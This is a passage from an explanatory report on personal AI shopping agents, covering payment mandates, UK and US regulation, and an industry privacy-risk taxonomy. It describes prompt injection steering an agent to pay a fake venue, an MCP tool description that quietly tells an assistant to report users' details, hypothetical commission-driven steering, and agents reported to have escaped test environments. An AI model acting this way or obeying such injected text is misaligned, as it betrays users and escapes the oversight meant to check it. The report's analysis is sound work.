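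UK law could produce a different result if the amounts were in pounds. The parent's instruction named no exact amount, and £480 is more than a parent who set a £300 limit could expect. If that instruction counts as the authorisation, the parent could ask for all £480 back. If the agent's acceptance of the final bill counts as the authorisation, the amount was exact and the parent has no right to this refund.

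### What a signed record can prove

Google's protocol is an attempt to supply the missing evidence. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records that nobody can alter without detection. According to AP2, a *checkout mandate* describes the purchase and goes to the seller, while a *payment mandate* authorises the payment. Each starts as an *open* mandate, which contains the user's limits, and becomes a *closed* mandate for one final purchase. The birthday party would work like this:

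1. The parent approves open mandates for a party venue on a Saturday, at no more than $300.
2. The agent chooses a venue, which sends signed terms that include the price.
3. The agent prepares closed mandates for that booking. If the parent is present, they see the final checkout and approve it. If not, the agent approves it for them, relying on the open mandates.
4. The venue gets the closed checkout mandate. Under UCP, a standard for online checkouts that can carry these mandates, the new signature also covers the venue's signed terms, so neither side can later dispute the price.
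5. The payment processor checks the closed payment mandate, accepts or rejects it, and sends a signed receipt to the agent and to the company that supplied the parent's payment details.

A $480 bill exceeds a $300 mandate, so a proper check should stop the payment whether the cause was a misread price, a prompt injection or a ticked box. This is the protocol's main advantage over an ordinary instruction, which an agent can lose, as Yue's email agent did.

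A valid record shows that someone approved certain limits, but not that the limits match what the parent meant. If the agent turns "no more than $300" into "$300 plus extras", a party host who charges for extras is within the mandate. A signature also doesn't show who was holding the phone, which matters if it was the parent's child. And if a prompt injection leads the agent to pay a fake venue $290, every signature will be valid and the amount will be within the limit.

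The record can even hurt the parent, because a signed mandate helps the seller defeat a chargeback. A parent who approved badly worded limits could be worse off than one with no record at all. UK law partly accounts for this, because a bank's record that someone used a card or other payment instrument isn't necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment. A mandate is also only evidence, so it doesn't determine who should pay when an agent stays within its limits and still gets cheated.

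### The dispute over friction

The Consumer Bankers Association held a symposium in autumn 2025 for banks, technology companies, shops, regulators and consumer groups. Bank representatives predicted that customers would call their bank first whenever an agent bought the wrong thing, even if the bank had done nothing wrong. If agents greatly increase the number of purchases, disputes could overwhelm systems designed for human shoppers. Banks' fraud checks may also fail. For example, a bank may flag a payment made far from the customer's home, but an agent running in the cloud may always pay from a distant location.

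The association also fears that agents will choose cheaper ways to pay, such as cryptocurrency, that lack zero-liability promises and chargebacks. The plans for AP2 already include support for digital currencies and instant bank transfers. Banks earn fees on card payments, so they have a commercial reason to warn about the alternatives, but consumers would still lose protections by switching.

The association prefers private rules for everyone involved, similar to those of the card networks, over immediate new laws. Participants also suggested banning shops from paying agents' providers to steer purchases, and giving consumers a right to challenge an agent's decision and see the data behind it. Only a small minority wanted legislation. The association acknowledges that waiting could leave consumers with little recourse if serious harm comes before new rules do.

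The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America took part, but the association kept most comments anonymous, so its paper is a poor guide to what consumer groups want. It reports doubts that people could bring small claims against providers or negotiate better terms. Some participants wanted consumers to have rights that a contract can't take away. *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), by Quick and her co-authors at FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, calls for clearer responsibility for errors and for safeguards to keep agents working in users' interests.

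The best argument for protecting consumers is that they can't inspect or repair an agent, while its provider can do both and can spread the cost of errors over millions of users. But if companies had to refund every purchase a user regretted, some users would blame the agent for their own choices, and shops might block agents. Requiring refunds only when an agent exceeded a recorded limit would reduce these problems, but it wouldn't help people whose agents were manipulated into purchases within that limit.

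Regulators could instead require a person to approve every purchase. David Kertai's *Agentic Commerce Needs Better Fraud Controls, Not More Friction*, published by the Center for Data Innovation on 30 November 2026, argues against this. The center is affiliated with the think tank ITIF. Kertai describes a business whose agent reorders office supplies from approved vendors. A criminal takes over a vendor's account or manipulates its listings, and the agent pays for supplies that never arrive. The account, product and amount all look normal, so conventional checks may miss the fraud.

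Kertai argues that having a person approve every order would recreate the work that agents are supposed to save without fixing the weaknesses that fraudsters exploit. A busy employee would probably approve the fake order too. Kertai would require confirmation only for unusual purchases, such as those from an unfamiliar supplier or above the spending limit. He also wants common standards that let shops verify an agent's identity and what its user has allowed it to buy.

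This approach is sensible for routine orders and fits Anthropic's warning about approval fatigue. If the agent had to ask for confirmation above $300, it would also have asked before spending $480 on the party. The approach would save less effort on personal errands, because nearly every venue will be unfamiliar to a family that books one birthday party a year. The agent would then have to ask often or treat unfamiliar venues as safe.

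Someone must also have a reason to pay for better fraud controls. Kertai points out that no law requires credit card companies to decline suspicious payments. They do so because the law limits their customers' losses, which leaves the companies with much of the cost of fraud. An agent's provider has less reason to prevent bad purchases as long as its users bear the loss.

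## How regulators classify harm to consumers

Regulators can give an agent's provider a reason to prevent bad purchases by treating the harm as a breach of the law, but they first have to decide which harms count. Four British regulators worked on this question publicly for much of 2026. One of them, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, set out seven kinds of risk in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026).

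The CMA also expects agents to benefit consumers. Comparing tariffs, switching providers and pursuing complaints take time and confidence, and households short of both tend to get worse deals. An agent that did this work in the background could help them a great deal. The CMA treats the risks partly as obstacles to adoption, because people who don't trust agents won't use them.

### The CMA's seven headings

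| Heading | How the harm comes about | What the CMA bases it on |
|---|---|---|
| Disloyalty | The agent pursues someone else's commercial goals and steers the user towards worse or dearer products | Reasoning, and its own cases against manipulative web design |
| Errors | The agent invents or misreads something and acts on it | Known faults of language models and unnamed industry analysis |
| Bias | Skewed data or decisions produce unfair results that are hard to challenge | Analogy with other AI systems |
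| Loss of agency and over-reliance | People who delegate for long enough become worse at noticing mistakes | Reasoning |
| Pricing and collusion | Sellers' agents react to one another and competition weakens | Its earlier work on pricing algorithms |
| Lock-in | Users can't take their data or their agent's memory to a rival | Reasoning about closed systems |
| Data protection, privacy and security | The agent needs personal data and authority to act, and either can be misused | Concerns raised by the data protection regulator |

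Under these headings, the CMA describes no actual case of an agent harming a consumer. It argues that many of the risks are based on existing evidence about AI and may become more acute as systems gain autonomy. That was reasonable in March 2026, when few people had an agent that could pay for things. Experiments fill some of the gaps by showing that shops can steer agents and that pricing agents can keep prices high, at least in simulations. Concerns about lock-in and over-reliance still depend mostly on reasoning.

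A shop's agent and a shopper's own agent can both be biased. The shop's agent may refuse refunds unfairly, or the shopper's may overlook a cheaper brand, but the shopper can replace only their own agent. The CMA worries that decisions are hard to contest because they involve many hidden steps. A customer who is refused a refund can't see how the shop's agent treated other customers.

Over-reliance builds gradually. Someone who no longer compares prices forgets what a normal price is and can't tell when the agent pays too much. The CMA suggests clear boundaries, prompts and ways to override the agent.

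Lock-in makes the other problems worse. Suppose a new agent would need six months to learn a user's habits, and its mistakes would cost the user £5 a month until then. Switching would cost £30 in total, so the old provider could make the user up to £30 worse off, through higher fees or poorer choices, before the user would be better off leaving. As remedies, the CMA proposes ways to move data between providers, common technical standards and secure digital identity.

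The pre-ticked party host in the birthday example illustrates a common problem that has no obvious place on the list. The agent isn't disloyal, because its provider gains nothing, and it hasn't invented or misread a price. The CMA's warning covers dark patterns in the agent's own design, not a shop's attempt to manipulate an honest agent. A company that tested its agent against the seven headings could easily miss this problem.

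### Who pays the agent?

The CMA's first heading covers an agent that is not a "faithful servant" to its user. The danger depends largely on how the provider makes money. OpenAI charges for Dots, while Meta offers most of Muse free and earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Another provider might take a commission from sellers or, like Amazon, own a shop. A subscription doesn't guarantee a loyal agent, since the provider can also take commissions. None of the evidence so far shows that Meta or OpenAI steers its users' purchases.

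To see how steering would work, suppose an agent gives each product *j* the score

*S*ⱼ = *V*ⱼ + λ*c*ⱼ,

where *V* is what the user gains from the purchase after paying for it, *c* is the commission the provider gets, and λ is the weight the agent puts on that commission. A loyal agent has a λ of zero. Say one hotel leaves the user £60 better off and pays £5 in commission, while another leaves the user £45 better off and pays £30. If λ is 1, the hotels score 65 and 75, so the agent books the second one. The user loses £15 and the provider gains £25. Any λ above 0.6 is enough to change the choice.

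The CMA is concerned about agents that optimise for engagement or "conversion", meaning the share of visits that end in a purchase. A company that trains its agent on completed sales may tilt it by accident, without anyone writing λ into the software. In their March 2026 foresight paper, the four regulators of the DRCF add that undisclosed partnerships may shape what an agent does. Even a perfectly loyal agent could miss a better offer at a shop that blocks it, as Amazon blocks Muse.

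Personalisation makes it hard to detect when an agent steers people towards options that pay a commission. On an ordinary comparison site, people who type the same search see similar lists, so a journalist can notice that one sponsor always comes top. A personal agent picks one hotel for one person, based on their calendar and emails. It can usually give a true reason for choosing a more expensive hotel, such as a quieter street or a shorter walk to a meeting. The user doesn't see what the agent would have picked without the commission, and comparing results with a friend doesn't help much because the friend wants different things.

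An agent's bias toward purchases that pay commissions would show up across many purchases. An auditor could test for it by rerunning a random sample of errands with all information about commissions removed. A loyal agent would make about the same choices as before. But this test requires the agent's records, which the provider holds.

### What loyalty would require

Human agents owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which requires them to disclose payments from others. They also may not put their own interests or another client's first, or use the client's confidential information for their own ends. A client can waive these protections, but only after learning the relevant facts.

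A provider under this duty would have to keep λ at zero or get the user's informed consent. It couldn't tell a seller the most its user would pay, and it would need consent to act for both buyer and seller in the same deal. This last conflict is realistic, since Anthropic's Claude models bargained on both sides of every sale in *Project Deal*. A provider in that position knows both sides' limits and could favour whichever customer pays it more.

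Informed consent is hard to obtain. A user who has read a general clause that the provider "may earn commission" still won't know that a particular hotel booking left them £15 worse off, and a warning before every purchase would add to approval fatigue. A provider could avoid the conflict by charging a flat fee or passing commissions on to its users. If the user received the £30 commission in the hotel example, the second hotel would leave them £75 better off, against £65 for the first, and would then be the better choice.

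Approval settings can also involve a conflict of interest. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, notes that some agents pause before every action while others complete a whole job unsupervised. It treats this as a design choice and argues that it matters whether the developer, the deploying company or the user makes it. A provider paid for each completed purchase would prefer fewer pauses. It could present this to users as convenience, although they would lose the chance to reject a biased choice.

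UK law does not impose a duty of loyalty on everyone who helps a customer choose. In August 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that car dealers who took commission from lenders for arranging buyers' loans did not owe the buyers this duty. One buyer still won his case under consumer credit law, partly because the commission was so large. AI agent providers could argue that they, too, are businesses with their own interests. Users could reply that a car dealer is obviously selling something, whereas people use a personal agent because it acts for them.

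For now, the CMA relies on disclosure. Its guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), gives the example of a service whose agent finds customers the cheapest deals. The service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers. Disclosure is a weaker requirement than a duty of loyalty, because a company can disclose a conflict of interest and still act on it.

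### From a discussion paper to a warning

Several of these risks fall outside the CMA's remit. A single shopping assistant can raise questions for the CMA, the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator, Ofcom.

The DRCF's foresight paper, published on 31 March 2026, was explicitly not a statement of policy. It covered most of the risks the CMA identified and added more on governance. When several agents work together, errors can spread from one to the next, and it becomes hard to establish which company is responsible. A network of agents can also cause harm even when each agent appears harmless. The regulators wanted clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person. In *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin concludes from the paper that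 agents, like employees, should get data only on a need-to-know basis.

That summer, the DRCF's *Call for Input* on AI and the consumer interest asked how far people should be expected to understand and manage AI's risks. The answer affects which protections consumers need. Consumers who can't understand a conflict of interest and act on it need rules about how the agent behaves, because disclosure doesn't protect them.

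The regulators became firmer after Muse and Dots appeared in the United States. In early October, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reported the ICO's warning that companies must still protect personal data when an AI system acts by itself. On 30 October, all four regulators published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

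On 16 November the DRCF's members (2026) wrote to the Chancellor, two other cabinet ministers and the Minister for AI. They complained that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026). According to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), which draws on two published summaries of the letter, companies must check before launch whether they need a licence, assess the risks and put safeguards in place. They must assess later changes to the product in the same way.

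The letter reportedly names three risks to address: fraud and scams, unexpected sharing of personal data, and misleading recommendations, decisions or information. It also requires agents to leave users in control. This list is much narrower than the CMA's, which makes sense in a warning about imminent launches, because one badly designed agent can leak data on its first day, while collusion and lock-in take many agents or many months. But these slower harms are harder to reverse, and a company could satisfy the letter's list without considering them.

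### When an agent needs a licence

The FCA followed on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), addressed to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. An agent that only gives information may not need the FCA's permission. Stan (2026) explains in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that this changes when an agent starts transactions, moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions. The provider must then work out which of these activities require authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology company.

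Authorisation matters to consumers because authorised firms must follow the Consumer Duty. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, describes the duty as requiring firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. This goes further than a ban on misleading people. A firm whose agent regularly moved a customer's rent money into a savings account they couldn't withdraw from might break the duty even if the agent had described the account accurately.

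Some products will need authorisation from the start, and others may need it later as they take on new functions. An agent that begins by summarising bank statements might later suggest a loan and eventually apply for one, with no change to its name or terms, so the FCA plans to keep assessing such services as they change.

Banks also have to prepare for customers who use agents to deal with them. The FCA expects them to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has agreed to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. They should also consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent or made from a wallet it controls. If a bank knowingly accepts such payments, it may find it harder to argue later that it saw only a normal login. Refusing them avoids this problem, but customers then can't use their agents to pay.

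Senior managers at a regulated firm remain responsible for an AI system even if another company built it. The FCA offers help with testing and plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with companies and policymakers, but has not set a date. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported on 30 November that the FCA had also outlined good and poor practice and said agents need clear limits.

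### Is existing law enough?

The regulators said in their October statement, as reproduced by KBY Technologies, that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". The best argument for relying on existing law is that it is based on what happens to the consumer, whatever technology the business uses. A false claim that a sale ends tonight is unlawful whether a web designer or an agent makes it. Under the CMA's guidance, a business is as responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even if someone else supplied the agent. The CMA can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

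A new law would also have to define an agent, and definitions go out of date quickly. The DRCF's March assessment of agents' level of autonomy looked dated within six months.

The case for new law is that existing rules can apply to agents without protecting consumers. Consumer law forbids misleading customers, but users can't complain about a bias that costs them £15 if they never notice it. Comparing agents to employees also has limits. Under that comparison, a company is responsible for what its agent does wrong, but a shop assistant has no duty to find the customer the best deal, and many people expect that from a personal agent. The CMA acknowledges that agents raise new questions about whether the current framework is "fit for purpose".

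In July, PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA was also calling for tougher AI rules. Parliament decides which activities need authorisation, so the FCA can't bring an agent under the Consumer Duty just because it is risky. Participants in DRCF discussions on agents said that data protection rules take a long time to navigate, and that small firms in particular need guidance. A start-up that can't afford lawyers to interpret an old statute, as Meta can, may give up or guess.

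Existing law probably covers an agent that lies to its user, and the regulators are right to reject companies' excuse that the software did it. The law is much weaker against an agent that quietly acts against its user's interests. Two fairly narrow rules would help most here, and neither requires a general law on AI agents. One is a duty to act in the user's interest when choosing purchases, and the other is a duty to keep records that an auditor can test.

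Public services are a larger gap. Tom Loosemore, who helped set up the UK's Government Digital Service, points out that the four regulators are mainly concerned with consumers, not with citizens who use public services. In November 2026 he knew of no published government position on agents that use these services for people. He argues that the rules for such agents shouldn't simply be copied from those for shopping agents, because public services are universal and often have profound consequences. If the government waits, he expects the big technology companies to shape the rules in their own interest.

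If an agent fills in a benefit claim and understates the user's income, the user may face a demand for repayment or an accusation of fraud. Refund rules don't help because a benefit isn't a purchase, and the user can't switch to another provider as a shopper could. The government would have to decide whether an agent may log in as a citizen, whether a declaration completed by software counts as that person's own, and how to correct the agent's mistakes. A ban would be simple, but it would hurt people who struggle with forms, and the DRCF thinks agents could make services more accessible to some of them.

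### The American approach

In the United States, the FTC also relies on existing law, but it has no comparable list of risks. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, October 2026), an opinion column for a privacy professionals' association, draws mainly on a talk the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, gave on 25 September. Ferguson said it was too early for new laws and warned against letting established companies decide how they should be regulated. He also rejected talk of agents as if they were people, arguing that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

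This was a change of emphasis for Ferguson. In 2024 he had opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that the FTC could not call a general tool unfair without proof of substantial injury that people couldn't avoid, and under his leadership the FTC later cancelled the settlement. The new message concerns companies whose own agents cause the harm. By the end of September 2026 the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR. The investigation reportedly covers how they control agents and handle consumer data, as well as incidents in which agents escaped their test environments.

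A test based on injury can cover harms that nobody has thought to list, such as a shop tricking an honest agent, but regulators usually apply it after the harm has happened. British regulators want companies to bring them a plan for known risks before launch, whereas the FTC mostly investigates after harm occurs. Both struggle to deal with small overcharges, because somebody has to find them and add them up.

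Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" may matter more than the difference in method. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what the agent was permitted to do and which limits the company enforced. These logs could also help British users challenge an agent's choices, but only if they recorded the options the agent rejected, because a log of permissions alone can't show whether its choices were biased.

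According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm argued in Senate testimony that American hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents. The main federal statute requires that a person "intentionally access" a computer, and a company whose agent breaks in unprompted may not have intended to. The UK's flexible approach is also diverging from the EU's AI Act, and the law firm Ashurst expects this to have a significant effect on companies that operate in both.

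### People who are nobody's customers

The British lists mostly cover harms to customers. The CMA's guidance concerns how businesses treat the people they sell to, and the FCA's Consumer Duty protects the customers of financial firms. The four regulators' foresight paper mentions broader social concerns but sets them aside to concentrate on the risks that the regulators are "mandated and best placed to address".

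Data protection law extends furthest beyond customers, because it protects anyone whose personal data an organisation handles. It exempts purely personal or household activities, so it is unlikely to apply to a parent who stores a guest's allergy in an agent. The exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the agent, so the guest's family could ask the company what data it holds about their son and, in many cases, have it corrected or deleted. They would first have to find out that the data exists and which company has it, and none of the regulators' lists requires an agent to tell them.

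Consumer law would do little for someone like the man who came for Matt Robb's keyboard, because it governs purchases from businesses and he was buying from another individual. The false message he received was the kind of misleading information the November letter warns about, but Meta owes its duties as a seller mainly to Robb, its user.

Small shops are businesses, so they fall outside consumer protection too. The CMA could help them through its competition powers. It can designate a large technology company as having strategic market status and then act against practices that exclude rivals or limit choice. That might help a stationer in a dispute with a company as big as Amazon, but not with a small provider whose agent keeps placing false orders.

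Scott Shambaugh's case fits regulators' categories of consumer harm worst, because he bought nothing and had no provider to complain to. In Britain he might have a claim for defamation or misuse of his data, but he would first have to identify the agent's operator.

A duty of loyalty could leave some outsiders worse off. To serve its user, a loyal agent might reserve five venues and cancel four at the last minute, or pretend to be human to get better prices from sellers. Human agents are not allowed to deceive others just because it helps a client, and an AI agent's provider would need to build in the same limit.

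## How an industry consortium is drafting a taxonomy of agents' privacy risks

An engineer testing an agent needs a specific failure to look for, such as the agent passing on a child's diagnosis to people who have no reason to know it. The CMA's heading "data protection, privacy and security" is too broad to test against. On 1 October 2026 MLCommons, an engineering consortium, published the first draft of its Agent Privacy Risk Taxonomy, which is meant to lead to tests for specific failures. According to *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026), the draft lists 25 numbered risks in five domains and sets out six stages for working through an incident, from its trigger to the harm it caused.

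### From a draft to a benchmark

MLCommons is best known for MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that the industry uses to compare how well computer systems train and run AI models. The consortium has more than 125 members, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontiers Workshop* (2026). In 2024 it started a programme on AI risk and reliability, which now includes the Privacy and Confidentiality Working Group that produced the draft.

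The draft is 15 pages long and lists its 19 authors alphabetically, without their employers. On its website, the working group introduces Kristie Chon Flynn, who is in charge of data protection at Google, and Vinh Nguyen, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer. They wrote the announcement with Andrew Gruen, who is not one of the draft's authors. Gruen is MLCommons' standards lead and also runs a consultancy, according to the New York Academy of Sciences' *Andrew Gruen, PhD*.

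The working group invites comments from "the AI community" and plans to revise the draft in response. Volunteers need no experience or qualifications to join the wider programme, according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*. But a teacher who gets messages from parents' agents probably doesn't think of herself as part of the AI community, and may never hear that she can comment.

MLCommons aims to have benchmarks based on the taxonomy in 2027. Volunteers in its programme first collect a pool of tests, using the taxonomy as a list of failures to write tests for. A benchmark then uses some of those tests and summarises the results so that non-experts can act on them.

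MLCommons (2025) had already planned a series of levels for testing agents in general. At the first level above research grade, an agent can solve its task in normal circumstances. At the second, it also stays within its intended task, and at the third, it protects confidential data. The new taxonomy could help define what an agent must do to reach this third level. The February version of the plan (MLCommons, 2026) gives priority to tasks for agents that are close to real use, so personal agents should be early candidates.

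### Solove's sixteen problems and NIST's formula

The working group built on existing privacy frameworks, above all the taxonomy that the American law professor Daniel Solove published in 2006. Solove thought "privacy" covered too many different things for a single definition to be useful, so he listed 16 kinds of activity that can harm people and sorted them into four groups. A personal agent that plans a birthday party could cause problems in each group.

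| Solove's group | Activities | Example from the party |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Surveillance, interrogation | The agent monitors the class's group chat to learn when families are free |
| Processing | Aggregation, identification, insecurity, secondary use, exclusion | The agent uses a guest's allergy in a later, unrelated task |
| Dissemination | Breach of confidentiality, disclosure, exposure, increased accessibility, blackmail, appropriation, distortion | The agent tells other families about a guest's illness |
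| Invasion | Intrusion, decisional interference | The agent sends a family repeated reminders late at night |

*Exclusion* means keeping data about people without telling them or giving them a say in its use. This happens to a boy whose mother's agent keeps a file on him.

The second source is a privacy risk model that NIST, the US standards institute, published in 2017 for federal agencies. It separates what a system does from what then happens to a person. Anything a system does with personal information, such as collecting, storing or passing it on, is a *data action*. The risk from each data action is

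risk = likelihood that it causes a problem × impact if it does.

Suppose an agent sends a party invitation to the wrong address in 1 of 100 errands and reveals a child's diagnosis in 1 of 1,000. If a company rates the impact of the first problem as 2 and the second as 50, multiplying each impact by its frequency gives risks of 0.02 and 0.05, so the rarer problem deserves more attention.

The 2 and the 50 are hard to choose. NIST recognised that individuals suffer the harm while organisations do the calculation, so organisations may have to use their own losses, such as legal bills and damaged reputation, as a substitute for that harm. This works badly for third parties. If a guest's family never finds out which company's agent revealed the diagnosis, that company loses nothing from the leak.

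The working group also drew on NIST's general framework for managing AI risks. The group adds a focus on agents' behaviour to all of these sources.

### Leaks that don't appear in the answer

Much of the earlier work on language models and privacy dealt with memorisation, where a model repeats personal details from its training data. MLCommons says that with agents the risk moves "from what a model knows to what it does". An agent can leak a family's address it never memorised by looking it up in the user's contacts and pasting it into a form.

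The group also warns that agents can compromise privacy "even when their direct responses are secure". Gruen demonstrated how at the Future of Privacy Forum's June workshop. He had turned OpenAI's privacy policy into tools that an AI assistant could consult through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside software. When asked whether OpenAI trains its models on users' chats, the assistant gave a correct-looking answer with a citation.

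The tools' descriptions also included a request that the assistant report whom it had helped and with what. The server could therefore record the user's goal and main worry, and whether the user seemed to be a parent, a teenager or a business customer. Someone who asks how to delete a chat about a medical problem thereby reveals something about their health to the server. A test that checked only the assistant's answer would not detect this disclosure. Users of some assistants can click to inspect what was sent, but no standard display shows it.

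### One message to every family

Suppose a mother emails the parent organising a birthday party to say, in confidence, that her son has epilepsy and that strobe lights could cause a seizure. The organiser's agent reads the email and arranges for the venue to turn the strobe lights off. It then writes to all twelve invited families to say that there will be no strobe lights because the boy has epilepsy.

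The working group would trace this incident through six stages, but a simpler division into cause, event and impact shows why the order matters. The cause was that the agent stored the diagnosis with the other party details without recording that it was meant only for the parent and the venue. When the parent later asked the agent to update the families, it retrieved everything about the party and treated the diagnosis as part of the update.

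In this case, the event is the group message. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) points out that private information sent to a group reaches every member at once, so it has to be appropriate for all of them. The venue needed to know about the lights and arguably about the epilepsy, but the other families didn't need to know about either.

The impact begins when the twelve households read about the diagnosis. Some of their children will soon know too. A classmate may tease the boy, or another parent may quietly stop inviting him to sleepovers. His mother may stop telling other parents about his condition, which would put him in danger at the next party.

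Working backwards from the harm shows where someone could have prevented it. The agent could have stored the diagnosis with a note about who may see it, or deleted it once the venue had confirmed the arrangements. Before sending the message, it could have checked whether each detail was appropriate for the recipients. It could also have shown the parent a draft, but the parent already knows about the epilepsy and so might not have noticed that the message revealed it. Deleting the diagnosis from the agent's memory after the families have read the message doesn't undo the disclosure.

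### Starting from incidents instead

In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues also started with Solove's taxonomy, but they used 321 recorded incidents to assess whether, for each kind of risk, AI had created a new problem, made an old one worse or made no real difference. The incidents dated from 2013 to 2023 and came from a public repository of AI controversies, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The researchers identified 12 risks and left out speculative scenarios.

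Every category this method produces describes something that has happened, so a company can't dismiss it as science fiction. But the method covers only harms that someone noticed, reported and traced to AI. The epilepsy message might never enter such a database, because the families would probably blame the parent. Incident records are also a poor guide to new products. Records that end in 2023 can't include anything done by Muse or Dots.

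A list based on general frameworks can cover a harm before anyone suffers it, which is a good reason for MLCommons to work this way now. But people have to imagine the failures. Few would have predicted that an agent would delete Summer Yue's emails because it had compressed its own instructions, and a similar fault could cause an agent to lose the information that a diagnosis was confidential. A list made in advance also can't show how common each failure is, so testers may spend as much effort on an unlikely failure as on a minor one that happens every day.

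The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea combined elements of both approaches in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They took three areas of concern from earlier work, ran agents on realistic tasks and then studied what went wrong. This gave them five categories:

- failing to recognise that information is sensitive
- exposing information to the wrong audience
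- breaking an explicit rule about handling data
- retrieving, keeping or revealing more than the task requires
- using tools or records outside the task

Trial runs can reveal failures that nobody imagined or reported, but only in the situations testers set up. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) used 12 tasks, none involving an attacker. MLCommons could use trial runs to check its draft before 2027, and add real incidents as they become known. If testers keep finding leaks that don't fit any of the 25 risks, the list needs another category.

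### Do the categories overlap?

The epilepsy message fits at least three of the two institutes' five categories. The agent failed to treat a diagnosis as sensitive, sent it to the wrong audience and revealed more than the task required. A taxonomy with 25 risks is likely to have overlapping categories too, especially as it builds on Solove's. In Solove's terms, the message is both a breach of confidentiality, because it betrays the mother's trust, and a disclosure, because it changes how others see her son.

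Overlap does little harm in a checklist, where a tester simply thinks about the same problem twice. It matters more when people count failures, because one tester might record the message as an audience failure, another as excessive disclosure and a third as both. Their reports on the same agent would differ, and a company could improve its result in one category by relabelling its failures.

Testing for this is fairly cheap. For *EvoRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark of security risks to agents used at work, researchers asked 20 volunteers to classify 11 scenarios without seeing the intended answers. Six scenarios concerned how a risk enters the system and five concerned its effects. The researchers measured agreement with the statistic

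κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*),

where *A* is how often people agree and *C* is how often they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, while 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The volunteers' agreement, measured by κ, was 0.904 for entry points and 0.723 for effects. If there were five equally common effects, chance agreement would be 20%, and a κ of 0.723 would mean that two people agreed about 78% of the time. Yet the volunteers had rated the effects as clearer and more distinct than the entry points. This is a reason not to rely on asking readers whether categories seem clear, although the scenarios for effects may have been harder.

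Most volunteers chose the intended category in all 11 scenarios, which is encouraging. But they knew a lot about AI security, and the researchers had picked representative examples, which are tidier than real incidents. MLCommons could repeat the exercise with cases that are harder to classify, such as Matt Robb's address and the unexpected buyer, and include people from outside the industry. If participants disagreed, it could merge categories or set a rule for incidents that fit several, such as classifying each by the earliest failure in the chain.

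### What a test can score

The working group wants agents to practise data minimisation, which means using only the data they need to do what the user intended. Researchers can already test a simple version of this. Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, built a benchmark that checks whether web agents use potentially sensitive information only when necessary. Liu tested much the same thing with simulated bookings.

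Such tests work well when everyone agrees on what the task requires. A restaurant doesn't need a passport number, but reasonable graders could disagree about whether the venue needs to be told about epilepsy or only asked to turn off the strobe lights. Using an AI model as the grader would make the scores more consistent, but not necessarily right.

Leaks that build up over several steps are also hard to test for. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of research on agent privacy, found that each benchmark it covered tested only one place where data can escape, such as a database, the agent's memory or its messages to other agents. In the party example, the diagnosis moved from an inbox to the agent's memory and then into a message. An agent could pass separate tests of all three and still send the diagnosis, because the mistake was losing track of the mother's conditions along the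 way. The survey recommends controls and a benchmark that follow information through the whole process.

Impact, the last link in the chain, is harder still to measure. A simulation can show that an agent told twelve invented families about a boy's epilepsy, but not whether a real boy would lose friends over it. A benchmark can therefore score causes and events, but someone has to estimate the impact. Otherwise, that disclosure may count the same as telling one restaurant the user's middle name.

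Some of the 25 risks may have no good test by 2027. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), designed for audits, keeps categories that its tests don't yet cover and marks them as untested. One of these is the leakage of one customer's data to another. If MLCommons instead dropped untested risks from its results, buyers could easily take a good score to mean that an agent had none of those problems.

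A single overall score could mislead them too. An agent that handled 24 of the 25 risks perfectly and failed every test of the other would still average 96%. If that risk was exposing health information to the wrong people, a family with a sick child should probably choose another agent. Publishing a result for each domain, with a minimum standard for the most serious risks, would prevent much of this confusion.

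MLCommons would also have to keep some of the tests secret. At the June workshop, Bennett Hillenbrand, who works on its risk programme, argued that any public benchmark becomes a training set. If a company trains its agent to pass the published tests, the results show only that the agent is safe on those tests. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the tests are fair, so someone independent of the agents' makers should be able to inspect them.

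### People who never agreed

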